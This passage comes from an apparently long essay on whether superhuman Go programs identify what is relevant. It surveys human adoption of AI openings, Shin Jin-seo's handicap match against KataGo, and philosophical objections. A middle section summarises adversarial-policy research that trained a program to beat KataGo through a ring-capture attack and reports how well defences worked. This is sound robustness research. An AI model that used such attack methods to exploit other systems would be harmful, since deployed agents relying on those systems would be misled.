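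Winning chances are also an awkward unit for late moves. On tuesdaybornwhale's computer, White starts the game with a 60 percent chance of winning when given 7.5 points for moving second, but 44 percent when given 6.5. That one point changes White's chance by 16 percentage points, but a point makes almost no difference once one side is far ahead. If better openings now keep games close for longer, later mistakes will reduce winning chances by more than before, and slightly better play could look like no progress. Counting the points lost to each mistake would avoid this problem.

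Players may understand their openings even if their play late in the game does not improve. A professional may know exactly why an early invasion works and still misread a fight a hundred moves later. Shin and colleagues suggest that later positions may resemble each other too little for players to draw general lessons from them. A more direct test of understanding would look at games in which one player departs from a known sequence inside a corner. Professionals have learned more than the moves if they answer departures from the new joseki as well as they used to answer departures from the old ones.

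Other evidence suggests that players rely on memory. In the joseki study, Choi and colleagues found that professionals now spend less time on the standard sequences and more on later stages that they cannot prepare. Players have evidently prepared much of the opening at home. This is an efficient way to use a program, but it means a good opening move in a professional game is often weak evidence of what the player could have found at the board.

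### What copying shows about the moves

Even memorised moves are evidence about whether the programs' sense of relevance extends beyond the programs. Professionals may not consult a program during a game, so if the early 3-3 invasion worked only with superhuman calculation behind it, players who copied it would have gone wrong soon afterwards and lost, and most would have given it up. Instead, professionals who adopted new openings have kept using them against each other for years. Human players must therefore be able to use the advantage these moves give, whether or not they can explain it.

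Results of games between people give some direct support. Choi and colleagues report that younger professionals won 53.1 percent of their games against older ones in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5 percent from 2017 to 2019. Age may explain some of this increase, since the younger players were approaching their best years and the older players were moving past theirs. The team estimates that about 19 percent of the younger players' advantage came through better opening moves.

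Adoption also changes what human precedent contains. Expert games from before 2016 show what people had found important by themselves, but later ones partly reflect what people learned from programs, some of which had trained without any human games. A new program trained on recent professional games would learn what is relevant partly from machines, by way of people. In the argument from precedent, guidance about relevance passes from people to machines, but in Go it has also passed from machines to people since 2017.

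### Reasons for moves that come without any

A Go program gives win percentages and continuations, but no reasons that a teacher could pass on. Minocher (2024), in *The technological drama of AI*, studied how players dealt with this, using more than 800 posts on the Go forum r/baduk from 2016 to 2020 and newsletters of the American Go Association. Players questioned DeepMind's account of its program, worked out their own interpretations and helped build Leela Zero as an alternative that anyone could use. They were therefore more active than much of the scholarship on AlphaGo suggests, which treats them as an audience that was either enchanted or disappointed.

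Minocher quotes the Go researchers Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, who wrote in 2020 that the community's next task was to find new narratives for winning plans, "no matter whether these plans are present in the AIs or not". This is a sensible aim for a teacher, but it means that a popular explanation of a program's move may be a human invention. For example, the explanation that the wall in the 3-3 invasion has weaknesses helps a player decide when to invade, but it may or may not correspond to anything in AlphaGo's network. If it helps people find good moves in positions they have not studied, they have understood something about Go, though not necessarily about the program.

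In the forum thread *how has NN go engines changed way the top people play*, a strong amateur describes learning openings from books and professional games in the 1990s and later realising that the traditional theory was full of contradictions. No book could help this player improve further. After nine months of studying with a program, mostly on the early part of the game, the player reported being stronger. One person's impression is slight evidence, but in this case a machine's examples seemed to help the learner after human precedent no longer could.

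The essay *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI* is much more pessimistic. Its author taught at an online Go school and estimates that about half the students used a program in at least one of their games there. Many of them felt they were still making their own decisions. The author compares people who review games with a program to mathematics students who memorise rules and worked exercises and can follow each step of a proof, but are lost when an exam asks simple algebra questions in an unfamiliar form. A commenter adds that a move can look obvious once the program has shown it, even though the player is no more likely to find it next time. These observations come mostly from amateurs, and often from cheats, so they are weak evidence about professionals who review their own games for hours. They do explain why a player's feeling of having understood a move is poor evidence of understanding.

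At a conference in Seoul on 9 September 2026, Lee Sedol said that when a program offers ten moves, understanding about three of them is enough to be a top player, according to *AI Advances since AlphaGo* (Jang, 2026), a report in the Korean newspaper Financial News. He also said that after years of studying the programs, professionals understand them much better and have begun to play a human kind of Go again.

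Lee's figure of three in ten comes from a remark in a public conversation, not a measurement. But if it is even roughly right, the best players in the world use many moves that they cannot fully explain. Since all professionals can look up the same moves, it also suggests that players gain an advantage by understanding a few more of them than their opponents do. The return to human play that Lee describes would partly reverse the loss of variety after 2017. Choi and colleagues' data on corner sequences end in 2021, too early to test whether this has happened.

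Lee, a former champion, compared the gap between himself and Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, to the difference between heaven and earth. He said that he would now need handicap stones against Shin because of the progress of AI. Lee retired in 2019, so he would probably have fallen behind even without AI.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

Shin himself needed handicap stones against a program. In July 2026 he won a three-game match against KataGo in Seoul 2–1. In both of the games he won, he played Black with a two-stone handicap, so two black stones were on the board before KataGo made its first move.

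Shin lost the first game. He won the second, on 19 July, by 4.5 points after 290 moves and nearly five hours, Cheon (2026) reports in *"Humanity's Representative" Shin Jin-seo Overtakes AI with Two Stones*, in the Segye Ilbo newspaper. This made him the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, even with a two-stone handicap. He won the deciding game two days later by 11.5 points after 221 moves, Kwon (2026) reports in *Shin's Move That Surpassed AI*, in the same newspaper.

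*With Two Handicap Stones, the World's Top-Ranked Korean Player Beat AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha, reports that in the third game Shin had five hours and then one 30-second overtime period, while KataGo had to play every move within 20 seconds. The two stones gave Shin a lead of about 18.5 points and a 99 percent chance of winning at the start. He had said beforehand that he would avoid fights and hold solid territory, and he largely did. His one big attack, starting at move 80, gave him a large sphere of influence from the top of the board to the centre, which he turned into territory.

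Shin's lead shrank by seven points over the third game, from 18.5 to 11.5. An interviewee in Lantz's *Go Lives* noted that this is about what White normally receives for moving second. Taken literally, the comparison would mean that Shin could have kept the game close with no handicap beyond the first move and no compensation for White. The interviewee called that idea absurd and did not really believe it. The doubt is reasonable, because a player with a huge lead can repeatedly give up a few points to keep the position simple, and the same moves would lose an even game.

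If Shin started the second game with the same lead, he gave up 14 points before the end. Half a point is enough to win an even game, so giving up seven or 14 points would normally mean a clear defeat. Two stones made up the difference in two of the three games, but three games are too few to show how often they would be enough.

Shin did better than most people in the Go world had expected. Guancha cites Korean press reports that KataGo had crushed other professionals who took two stones, and that many experts would have counted a single win for Shin as a success. He has trained with programs since 2017, but nobody can say how much they contributed to his result, because no professional of 2015 ever faced KataGo on these terms.

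The match shows that Shin's skill extends beyond memorised openings. He had no program to consult, and a game of 290 moves is far longer than any sequence he could have prepared. The interviewee in *Go Lives* was most impressed that he fought KataGo late in the middle of the second game, with his lead at risk, and still won. The large studies found that professionals in general had not improved at that stage of the game.

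## Positions where superhuman programs miss what matters

Three years before Shin's match, the amateur Kellin Pelrine beat a KataGo bot while giving it nine handicap stones, enough that a professional receiving them could expect to beat anyone. Pelrine learned the method from a program that loses to ordinary amateurs.

### An opponent trained to beat one program

Pelrine helped build that program. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) call it an adversary in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* because its only purpose was to beat KataGo. It started with random connections and learned much as KataGo had, but it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. It trained only on its own moves, so it did not learn to imitate its opponent. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo, and as it began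 to win, it faced stronger versions that were allowed more search.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while it was behind under the computer rules it had trained on, which count stones that human players would remove as dead. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, objected that this adversary would lose under the usual scoring. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost its next 1,000 games.

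They trained a second adversary against the patched program, and this one won by capturing stones. The table shows its results against unpatched KataGo. A visit is one step of the search.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than any human at 4,096 visits, and 10 million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer. The adversary's win rate at 10 million visits comes from only 50 games, so it could be off by more than ten percentage points either way, but the adversary clearly won more often than not. Training the adversary took 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

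### The ring of stones

The adversary gets KataGo to surround one of the adversary's groups with stones that join into a large ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties, the empty points next to it. KataGo could usually save the ring in time but plays elsewhere. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent, and often the estimate drops sharply only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

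In the Go forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, KataGo's developer, David Wu, posting as lightvector, suggested how the network goes wrong. To judge whether a group is safe, it may do something like start at one stone and follow the group in every direction, adding up liberties and eyes (the enclosed empty points, of which a group needs two) until it reaches the ends. Because a ring-shaped group has no ends, the network could keep going round and count the same eye twice, so a group with one eye that is about to die would look safe.

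Wu called this an oversimplification, but estimated that such a method would work on more than 99.9 percent of the data from natural games. Even when the method fails in principle, the ring often survives for other reasons, so training does little to make the network learn anything harder. Wang and colleagues found some supporting evidence inside KataGo by comparing two positions that differed by a single stone, which either closed the ring or left it open. A few parts of the network's 26th layer responded very differently to the two positions, while earlier layers did not. This shows where the problem arises, but not what the network computes there.

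Pelrine studied the adversary's games and then used the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also beat Leela Zero. He could exploit this weakness almost at will, whereas Lee Sedol's move 78 had exposed a weakness in AlphaGo once. The adversary itself won only 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero, which it had never trained against, but a player that loses to amateurs would normally win none.

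### Attempts at a repair

Wu first tried adding examples of the ring method, which became known as the cyclic attack, to KataGo's training. From December 2022, KataGo began 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions in which such an attack was under way. By May 2023 the retrained network was beating the original adversary in 94.1 percent of games without search, according to the researchers' project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 percent of its games against the May network at 4,096 visits, again by capturing rings. The attack probably still worked because the retrained network, as Wu had noted in another forum thread, *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, had improved mostly in positions a few moves from the capture. An attacker could still win by making the capture unavoidable earlier.

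Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. They attacked later KataGo networks, which had trained on many more hand-made positions. They also ran nine rounds in which an adversary learned to beat the network and the network then learned to beat that adversary. Finally, they replaced KataGo's network, whose layers mostly combine neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, in which any point can directly affect any other. If the local layers caused the weakness, the transformer should not have had it.

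| Defence | Visits per move | Wins for a newly trained cyclic adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The transformer needed 32,768 visits to reach the level of top humans, so it was a weaker player than KataGo, but it still shows that changing the architecture is not enough. Another adversary exploited a weakness unrelated to rings and beat the December 2023 network in 91 percent of games at 512 visits. KataGo gave away two stones, apparently evaluating the position as if it could recapture one, but the recapture would have illegally repeated an earlier position. The network receives an input that marks such illegal moves, but it probably learned to ignore this rule because the rule almost never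 affects the result in ordinary games.

*Beyond the Board*, the research group's summary, reports that the defences made successful attacks harder to carry out, and that the December 2023 network lost only 27 percent of games to its cyclic adversary at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also found it easy to defend against any attack that stays the same. But the retrained networks lost again when a new adversary changed the size of the ring or the shape of the stones inside it. People barely notice these differences and find every version about equally easy to defend against.

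Since the transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program plays only against an opponent that makes the same misjudgements. Later work suggests that self-play cannot be the whole cause. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained two networks on a million games by strong human players. On 24 of the original adversary's games, the attack had a 70 percent chance of succeeding against the network with only local layers, and a 24 percent chance against the one that also had transformer layers. The test was small, but the network with only local layers was vulnerable even though it had learned from human games.

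The failure occurs where human examples are rare, as the argument from precedent predicts, but large rings are just as rare in self-play, so neither kind of training teaches a network much about them. Amateurs cope with rings despite having seen few or none, because they can apply the capture rule, which is the same for a group of any shape.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to misjudge. But he considers the underlying problem unsolved, because rings can combine with other features of a fight in too many ways for hand-made examples to cover, so some combination will still defeat the network.

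KataGo has since adopted transformers. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports much stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but gives no results for rings. The latest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their attacks' win rates may not apply to current networks. Ju and colleagues' results give some reason to expect an improvement, but the pure transformer failed, so the weakness may remain.

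### Reacting to what does not matter

KataGo overlooks something relevant in the cyclic attack, and programs also change their judgement because of irrelevant things. Lan and colleagues took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones where they could not affect the result. In one position, Black could capture a large white group. After the researchers added two pointless stones, KataGo, searching 50 steps ahead of each move, saved four black stones instead and let the white group live.

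With that much search, Lan and colleagues could make KataGo choose a losing move somewhere in 13 of 19 games. Each game offered about 600,000 altered positions on average and one mistake was enough, so this does not mean that KataGo went wrong in two thirds of positions. Three amateurs checked a sample of the results and quickly recognised 90 percent of the added stones as pointless. They also recognised all the bad moves KataGo chose without search, but only 70 percent of those it chose with search.

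The network often went wrong because it relied too much on the latest move. In Go, the opponent's last move usually affects what to do next, but a pointless stone placed last draws the network's response to the wrong part of the board. When Lan and colleagues averaged the network's choice with its choice for the same stones played in a different order, one added stone was enough to cause a mistake in 58 percent of games instead of 84 percent. Wang and colleagues consider the test unrealistic, because the altered record implies that KataGo itself had just played one of the pointless moves. Longer search also removes many of the errors. KataGo itself judged which moves were bad, using 800 steps of search and the original good move as a hint.

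Chess engines have a similar problem. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for pairs of positions that must have the same value, even if nobody knows what that value is. For example, turning the board by 90 degrees doesn't change a position's value if there are no pawns and nobody can castle. They gave such pairs to Leela Chess Zero, with 400 steps of search, and compared its expected scores.

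| What changed | Positions | Score differed by over 5 points out of 100 | By over 25 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board turned or reflected | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Leela's recommended move played | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move played | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| White and Black swapped | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

Large errors were rare. Turning the board caused the most, partly because Fluri and colleagues compared eight versions of each position, which gave more chances for a discrepancy. These positions were also artificial and had no pawns, unlike most positions in Leela's games. But some errors could lose a game. In a position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended a rook move that allowed White to force checkmate. After that move, its estimate for Black fell to zero.

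Eight times as much search reduced the failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Stockfish also failed every type of check, including in a version with a handwritten evaluation function, so this kind of inconsistency is not limited to networks trained by self-play. A program that cannot calculate to the end of the game will sometimes change its estimate when it searches one move further, as human players do.

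### Did KataGo ever understand life and death?

The cyclic attack supports a more damaging interpretation, that KataGo may never have learned what makes a group live or die. It may have learned only a substitute that gives the same answer in nearly all the positions of its own games, like the one in Wu's account of the endless count. On this view, KataGo's strength shows only that the difference rarely matters, and even its correct judgements of ordinary groups do not rest on the facts that make those groups safe.

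A defender of the programs can reply that experts have blind spots too. Move 37 exposed one, and nobody concluded that professionals had never understood Go. Wu says that people also misjudge some looped groups at first, because an eye that would be false in an ordinary group can be real in a loop. The test was also harsher than any that people face. The adversary trained for the equivalent of six years on one graphics processor, against an opponent that could not learn from its defeats, whereas a professional who lost a ring this way would be careful the next time.

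KataGo's mistake only partly resembles the professionals' misjudgment of move 37. They had undervalued a shoulder hit whose benefit was hard to measure, whereas KataGo put its chance of winning at 99 percent when dozens of its stones were about to die. Another difference is that, according to Wu, a person usually grasps looped groups after a few examples and an explanation, while a network needs examples of many variations. Some of that advantage comes from language, since nobody can explain the idea to KataGo in words.

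The best available test of why KataGo misjudges rings is how well a repair carries over to new cases. If KataGo had merely lacked experience of rings, training on some sizes and shapes should let it handle others about as well as it handles equally rare fights without rings. If training instead patches a faulty count case by case, small variations should keep defeating it. The results of Tseng and colleagues mostly fit the second prediction. One new adversary beat the network from the nine-round defence in 81 percent of games at 512 visits. But it won only 4 percent at 4,096 visits, where the original adversary had beaten the unrepaired network almost every time. The training had evidently helped beyond the trained examples, if only in combination with search.

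Examining KataGo's internals could further test Wu's explanation. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes how researchers altered a network's internal record of a game board without changing the moves it had received. The network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board, which is strong evidence that it used the record. A similar experiment could look for KataGo's internal count of a ring's eyes and liberties. If the count is too high, and lowering it makes KataGo defend the ring, Wu's explanation is probably right. If the count is correct and KataGo still fails to defend the ring, the error has another cause.

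For now, the evidence favours the substitute interpretation for large rings, but that interpretation does not extend easily to everything KataGo has learned. A substitute that is right in more than 99.9 percent of cases still identifies what is relevant in those cases, and professionals have improved by studying programs with the same flaw.

In each of these failures, the program had a goal but misjudged which facts on the board mattered for winning. When KataGo lost a ring, the rule that decides the winner applied as clearly as in any other game, and KataGo was wrong about whether it was winning. Wu could retrain it with the same reward for winning because that reward already counted the lost games as failures. Even the passing trick worked under the scoring rules that KataGo had trained on.

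## The objection that the rules supply the significance

Go has a rule that says who has won, but most human activities do not. Critics of the inference from games to relevance start from this difference. They argue that the rules and the goal of winning did the part of the work that is hard everywhere else:

1. The rules of a game like Go fix every possible situation, action and result in advance.
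2. People chose what counts as winning and gave it to the program as its goal.
3. So the program finds only what serves a goal that people handed to it.
4. Open-ended domains, such as art, politics and most of daily life, hand over no such goal.

Critics draw a weaker and a stronger conclusion from this objection. The weaker one is that success in games doesn't show that a machine could pick out what is relevant in an open-ended domain. The stronger one is that nothing matters to the program even in the game. This stronger conclusion doesn't depend on the contrast with open-ended domains, but it requires the extra premise that a goal set by someone else cannot make anything matter to whoever pursues it.

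Neither conclusion implies the other. Someone could believe that winning matters to AlphaZero and still doubt that its method would work in a hospital. A machine might also excel in every domain without caring about anything.

### Winning at a game and changing what counts as good

Sean Dorrance Kelly, a Harvard philosopher, argues for the weak conclusion in MIT Technology Review's *A philosopher argues that an AI can't be an artist* (2019). Kelly grants that AlphaGo was creative in an important sense, but calls Go a "toy domain" because a strategy in it is good if and only if it wins. In the arts, what counts as good can change. For example, the composer Arnold Schoenberg wrote music in which none of the twelve notes of the scale dominates. Listeners eventually accepted it, and it changed their understanding of what music is.

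Programs can write chorales that experts mistake for Bach's, since Bach's style gives them a standard to meet. Kelly thinks a program that rewrote its own rules of composition could also produce music as strange as Schoenberg's once was. He argues that this would still not be Schoenberg's kind of creativity, because people heard in Schoenberg's music a vision of what the world should be, and they cannot accept an algorithm's output as expressing one. That last claim is about how people should interpret a machine's work, so nothing a machine produced could refute it.

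Kelly's contrast between Go and music is less sharp than he makes it. Go players judge moves by many standards besides the final result, and some of those standards changed after 2016, including the one against the early 3-3 invasion. The Go community accepted the change, as Kelly requires for an idea to count as creative. He could reply that players revised their standards only because the new moves won more often, whereas music has no wins or losses to test its standards against. That is correct, and the premise that people chose what counts as winning is unaffected.

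Kelly also imagined a machine that settles a famous open problem in mathematics. He thought that experts who could follow the proof would applaud, and might even call the machine a creative mathematician, but that the achievement would resemble AlphaGo's more than Schoenberg's. Such a case arose in October 2026, when OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

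A proof, like a game, has a definite standard of success, but a mathematician may introduce any concept that helps, including new ones. The proof therefore suggests that a machine can find what serves a goal in a domain much less confined than a board game. It is not evidence about human precedent, because such systems learn from human mathematics and people chose the problem. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners made a point close to Kelly's. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but wrote that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. Whether anyone can check that a goal has been met may therefore matter more than whether the domain is a game.

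### Locked strategies

The philosopher Lorenzo Magnani attributes the limits of game programs to what stays fixed during a game. In *Human Abductive Cognition Vindicated*, Magnani (2022) calls a strategy "locked" when the board, the pieces and the rules cannot change and only the number and positions of the stones can. Magnani's *AlphaGo, Locked Strategies, and Eco-Cognitive Openness* (2019) points out that no stone of a new colour appears during a game and the board never becomes hexagonal, so players can improve only their strategies.

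Magnani ranks Go below medical diagnosis in creativity, and diagnosis below scientific discovery. A doctor chooses from known diseases, but new research can add to them, and the evidence comes from the patient's body and from instruments that keep improving. A scientist may also find unexpected kinds of evidence and borrow models or analogies from any other field. Magnani (2025) accordingly writes in *Abductive Intelligence, Creativity, Generative AI* that move 37 was innovative only within the constraints of Go.

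The ranking is reasonable as a description of the three activities, but it has not predicted well where machines would fail. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a system that worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from a medical journal, it was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for generalist physicians with reference materials. Diagnosis is more open than Go, but each of these cases had a known answer to mark the system against, and medical knowledge is human precedent. The result is therefore compatible with the premise that open-ended domains supply no goal, but it counts against treating openness in Magnani's sense as a barrier.

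Magnani also concedes that human Go players are locked in, though he argues that they are less so than AlphaGo because they can draw on skills from other parts of their lives. That may well be true, but those skills did not help them find the moves that the programs found. If this openness is an advantage, it must be one outside the game.

### Choosing from a list and making the list

In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Johannes Jaeger, John Vervaeke and colleagues (2024) use a distinction between small and large worlds that goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world, the problem is already defined and all the information needed to solve it is available. In a large world, problems are poorly defined and much of the information is missing or misleading. Jaeger and colleagues hold that algorithms exist only in small worlds. An organism lives in a large world, so it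 has to turn its situation into a well-defined problem before it can solve it, and they argue that no algorithm can carry out this first step.

A story from the *Zhuangzi*, a Chinese text from before 221 BCE, shows what acting in a large world requires. Zappulli's *Chinese philosophy exposes the limits of AI creativity* retells it as an example of seeing things in a new way, which he considers possible only for living beings. Huizi receives a gourd weighing more than 100 pounds. People normally made gourds into containers and ladles, but this one is too heavy to lift when full and too big to scoop with, so he destroys it. His friend Zhuangzi asks why he didn't make it into a vessel and float on the rivers and lakes.

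A Go program always has a list of the moves it can make, and picking out what is relevant means choosing from that list. The point where AlphaGo placed its stone at move 37 was among the legal moves from the start of the game. Nobody had given Huizi a list of the things one can do with a gourd, so he had to think of possible uses as well as choose among them.

This is a real difference, but part of it depends on how one describes the action. A robot has a fixed set of motor commands, and a person can only contract muscles. Floating on a lake in a gourd is a long sequence of such actions, just as a plan in Go is a sequence of legal moves. But the world does not settle what each action will lead to, or whether the result is good, as exactly as the rules of Go do. The gourd might leak, and Huizi might not want to go boating. Because the rules of Go settle both matters, AlphaZero could generate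 millions of games without anyone having to judge the results.

The weak conclusion that still holds is that AlphaZero's record does not show how well its method would do where actions have unknown consequences and nobody can say for certain whether the outcome is a success. Jaeger and colleagues make the much bolder claim that no algorithm could cope with such a world, but the weak conclusion does not depend on it.

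### What the winning rule leaves open

The program does find only what serves its goal, but the word "only" understates this, because picking out the relevant facts consists of finding what serves a goal. If the rule about winning had already picked out those facts, the program would have had little left to find.

Each of the 361 points on a Go board is empty, black or white, which gives 3³⁶¹, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁷², arrangements. About 1.2 percent of them, or roughly 2 × 10¹⁷⁰, are legal. The rule that determines the winner applies only when a game is over, and it does not mention corners, influence, weak groups or the fifth line.

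The program could not have filled this gap by checking everything. In its longer training run, AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games with 1,600 simulations per move. If a game lasted about 200 moves, that makes:

29,000,000 × 200 × 1,600 ≈ 9 × 10¹² simulations

Even if every simulation had reached a different position, the program would have examined fewer than one legal position in 10¹⁵⁷. Anything it learned about the rest came from treating some features of the positions it examined as important and ignoring others.

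A critic can answer that the rules do settle everything in principle. Go is finite, both players see the whole board, and a half point in the scoring prevents draws, so in any position one side can force a win. A player with unlimited computing power could work out which side. In this logical sense, the significance of every stone follows from the rules. But theorems follow from axioms in the same sense, and mathematicians still have to find and prove them. Players who cannot calculate everything likewise have to judge what is relevant in a position, and the rules do not specify how.

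Lyre (2019), in *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?*, gives a simpler example of the difference between a goal and the means of reaching it. An earlier DeepMind system learned the Atari game *Breakout*, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall and scores for each stone it removes. The system discovered that it could dig a tunnel through the wall and send the ball behind it, which removed large numbers of stones. Experienced players knew this trick, but the developers did not. The scoring rule rewards removing stones and does not refer to tunnels. Lyre nevertheless treats the need to specify a target for AlphaZero as a clear limitation. This is compatible with the *Breakout* example, because that system found the tunnel by itself but was given the goal of scoring.

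Human masters provide a second reason to doubt that the winning rule supplied the significance. They played under the same rule as the programs and also had centuries of expert games, teachers and a professional's motive to win, yet they misjudged the early 3-3 invasion. If knowing the rule were enough to recognize what is relevant, they would not have made this mistake.

The difference may simply be practice. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games, while a professional who played ten games a day for sixty years would play about 219,000. But Go players together have surely played more than 29 million games, and their shared knowledge still contained this mistake. In any case, practice is not part of the rules, so a critic who explains the program's success by practice has accepted that the program learned what mattered rather than receiving it with the goal.

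These replies refute the suggestion that the rules supplied the program's sense of relevance, but they don't weaken the premise that people supplied its goal.

### Finding a game worth playing

The origin of Go itself needs explaining. John Haugeland, in *Having Thought* (1998), distinguished discoveries made within a game, such as that a rook is indefensible, from the discovery that there is a playable game at all, which he called disclosure. Jackman's *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* quotes him as saying that disclosure includes "an element of 'discovery' about the world", since most possible sets of rules would not produce a playable game.

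Demis Hassabis has asked in interviews whether an AI system could invent a game as good as Go. He imagines requesting a beautiful game that takes five minutes to learn and more than a lifetime to master, and that two people can finish in an afternoon. He ranks inventing such a game above move 37, which was a new idea within an existing game.

Programs have invented games on a smaller scale. Cameron Browne's program Ludi combined and altered the rules of existing games, played the new games automatically, and scored them for qualities such as drama and depth. One of its inventions, Yavalath, uses a board of hexagons. A player wins by getting four pieces in a row, but loses by getting three in a row first. A publisher has sold Yavalath as a board game.

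Ludi changed the board and the rules, which Magnani's locked player cannot do. But people supplied the old games, and Browne based the scoring on how human players had ranked games. Hassabis's imagined request also lists what would make the new game good. A program that met it would be impressive evidence against the weak conclusion, because it would show that finding what is relevant can extend to designing rules, but the program would not have decided for itself what makes a game worth playing.

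### Who upholds the rules

Haugeland's account of chess also leads to the strong conclusion. He argued that a chess player needs two kinds of skill. One is the ability to recognise and move the pieces and to see, for example, that a king is in check. The other is the ability to tell whether what happens on the board follows the rules. A player who finds a piece where no legal move could have put it will assume that someone knocked it or made a mistake, and will insist on sorting it out or else abandon the game. For Haugeland, a piece of wood counts as a rook only because players are committed to the rules and refuse to let violations stand.

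AlphaZero has no such commitment to the rules. The code around the network generates only legal moves, so the network never receives an illegal one and could not reject it if it did. KataGo's network had probably learned to ignore the ban on repeating a position, but its software still enforced the ban. On Haugeland's view, the people who write the code and run the matches uphold the game, and the program only produces moves.

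A programmer could make a machine check for rule violations and stop the game when it finds one. Haugeland would not accept this as commitment, because the machine could not refuse the instruction to check. His point is about responsibility, so how well the machine plays is irrelevant.

Jackman criticises Haugeland for making the standards of a domain correct by definition, so that anyone who revises them has changed the game. Jackman finds this plausible for chess and baseball but not for the rest of the world. If all the animals we call cats turned out to have been robots, we would have been wrong about cats, whereas on Haugeland's account there would never have been any cats. This criticism does not challenge Haugeland's view of chess. It also gives the weak conclusion some further support, because outside games the standards themselves can be mistaken and somebody has to discover that.

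Haugeland allowed for something similar in the interview, where he and Pagondiotis discuss how the world eventually tests people's skills, their equipment and institutions, and "even our sense of what is worth striving for". AlphaZero's games test only its moves, not the goal of winning.

### Winning without playing

The game designer Frank Lantz argues that no existing program plays games. In a 2024 essay, he compares AlphaGo to an extremely complicated version of a card that lists the best action for every blackjack hand. In his view, a person who follows the card is playing blackjack, but the card isn't. The dealer isn't playing either, because she has to follow a fixed procedure, and the players can stop the game and complain if she departs from it. The casino does seem to be playing, because it chooses to offer the game, sets the stakes, notices the results, and can change its strategy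 or quit.

O'Reilly and Claude (2026), in *AI Can Win a Game, but It Doesn't Know How to Play*, also distinguish winning from playing. They start from a remark by Rob Flickenger, who had created a game with AI and said that AI could win it. Claude, the second author, is Anthropic's language model.

Lantz thinks the distinction is substantive because it explains the cyclic attack. A mediocre amateur can beat KataGo with the same trick again and again, and nothing in the program registers that this keeps happening. Lantz writes that playing a game looks like what KataGo's developers do when they notice the losses, care about them and decide to change something.

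The comparison fits a finished network better than the system that trains it. The adversary beat a frozen copy of KataGo, but during training, a program's strategy changes in response to results. By Lantz's standards, a program in training is like the casino in that it adjusts to results, though it has not chosen to play and cannot quit.

The evidence has also gone against his explanation of the attack. Lantz expected the problem to be easy to fix once people noticed and cared. KataGo's developers cared a great deal, but in 2024 new adversaries were still beating the networks they had retrained, so their concern had not supplied what the networks lacked. The failure of his explanation doesn't refute the strong conclusion, but it removes the only support the games would have given it. Lantz also believes that engineers could build a program that sees the game it is in, so his version applies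 to today's programs, not to machines in general.

### Taking up an arbitrary goal

The goal of Go is just as arbitrary for people. They have no reason in ordinary life to surround empty points on a grid, and every living player learned the rules from someone else. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer, for example, wants the ball in the hole but will not carry it there by hand. Suits argued that players accept such inefficient rules only because doing so makes the activity possible.

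C. Thi Nguyen builds on this in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020) by distinguishing the goal of a game, which is to win, from a player's purpose in playing, which may be to enjoy the struggle or spend an evening with friends. In what Nguyen calls striving play, people take on the desire to win for the sake of the struggle and drop it when the game ends. For example, a party game is no fun unless everyone tries to win, but hardly anyone cares the next day who won.

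This is a problem for the extra premise behind the strong conclusion. If a goal set by someone else could never make anything matter to whoever pursues it, nothing in a game of Go would matter to human players either, which is plainly false. A defender can repair the premise by saying that people make the goal their own when they take it up for a purpose. AlphaZero has the goal of winning but no purpose in playing. The premise is much more plausible in this form.

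The repaired premise concerns only significance. Lantz mentions a guest at a card party whom the others pressure into being the fourth player at bridge. The guest has not freely adopted the goal of winning and may not care who wins, but can still see which card the next trick depends on. People can therefore identify what is relevant to a goal they have not made their own, and the absence of a purpose is no reason to think a program cannot do the same.

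### Ends that evolution gave

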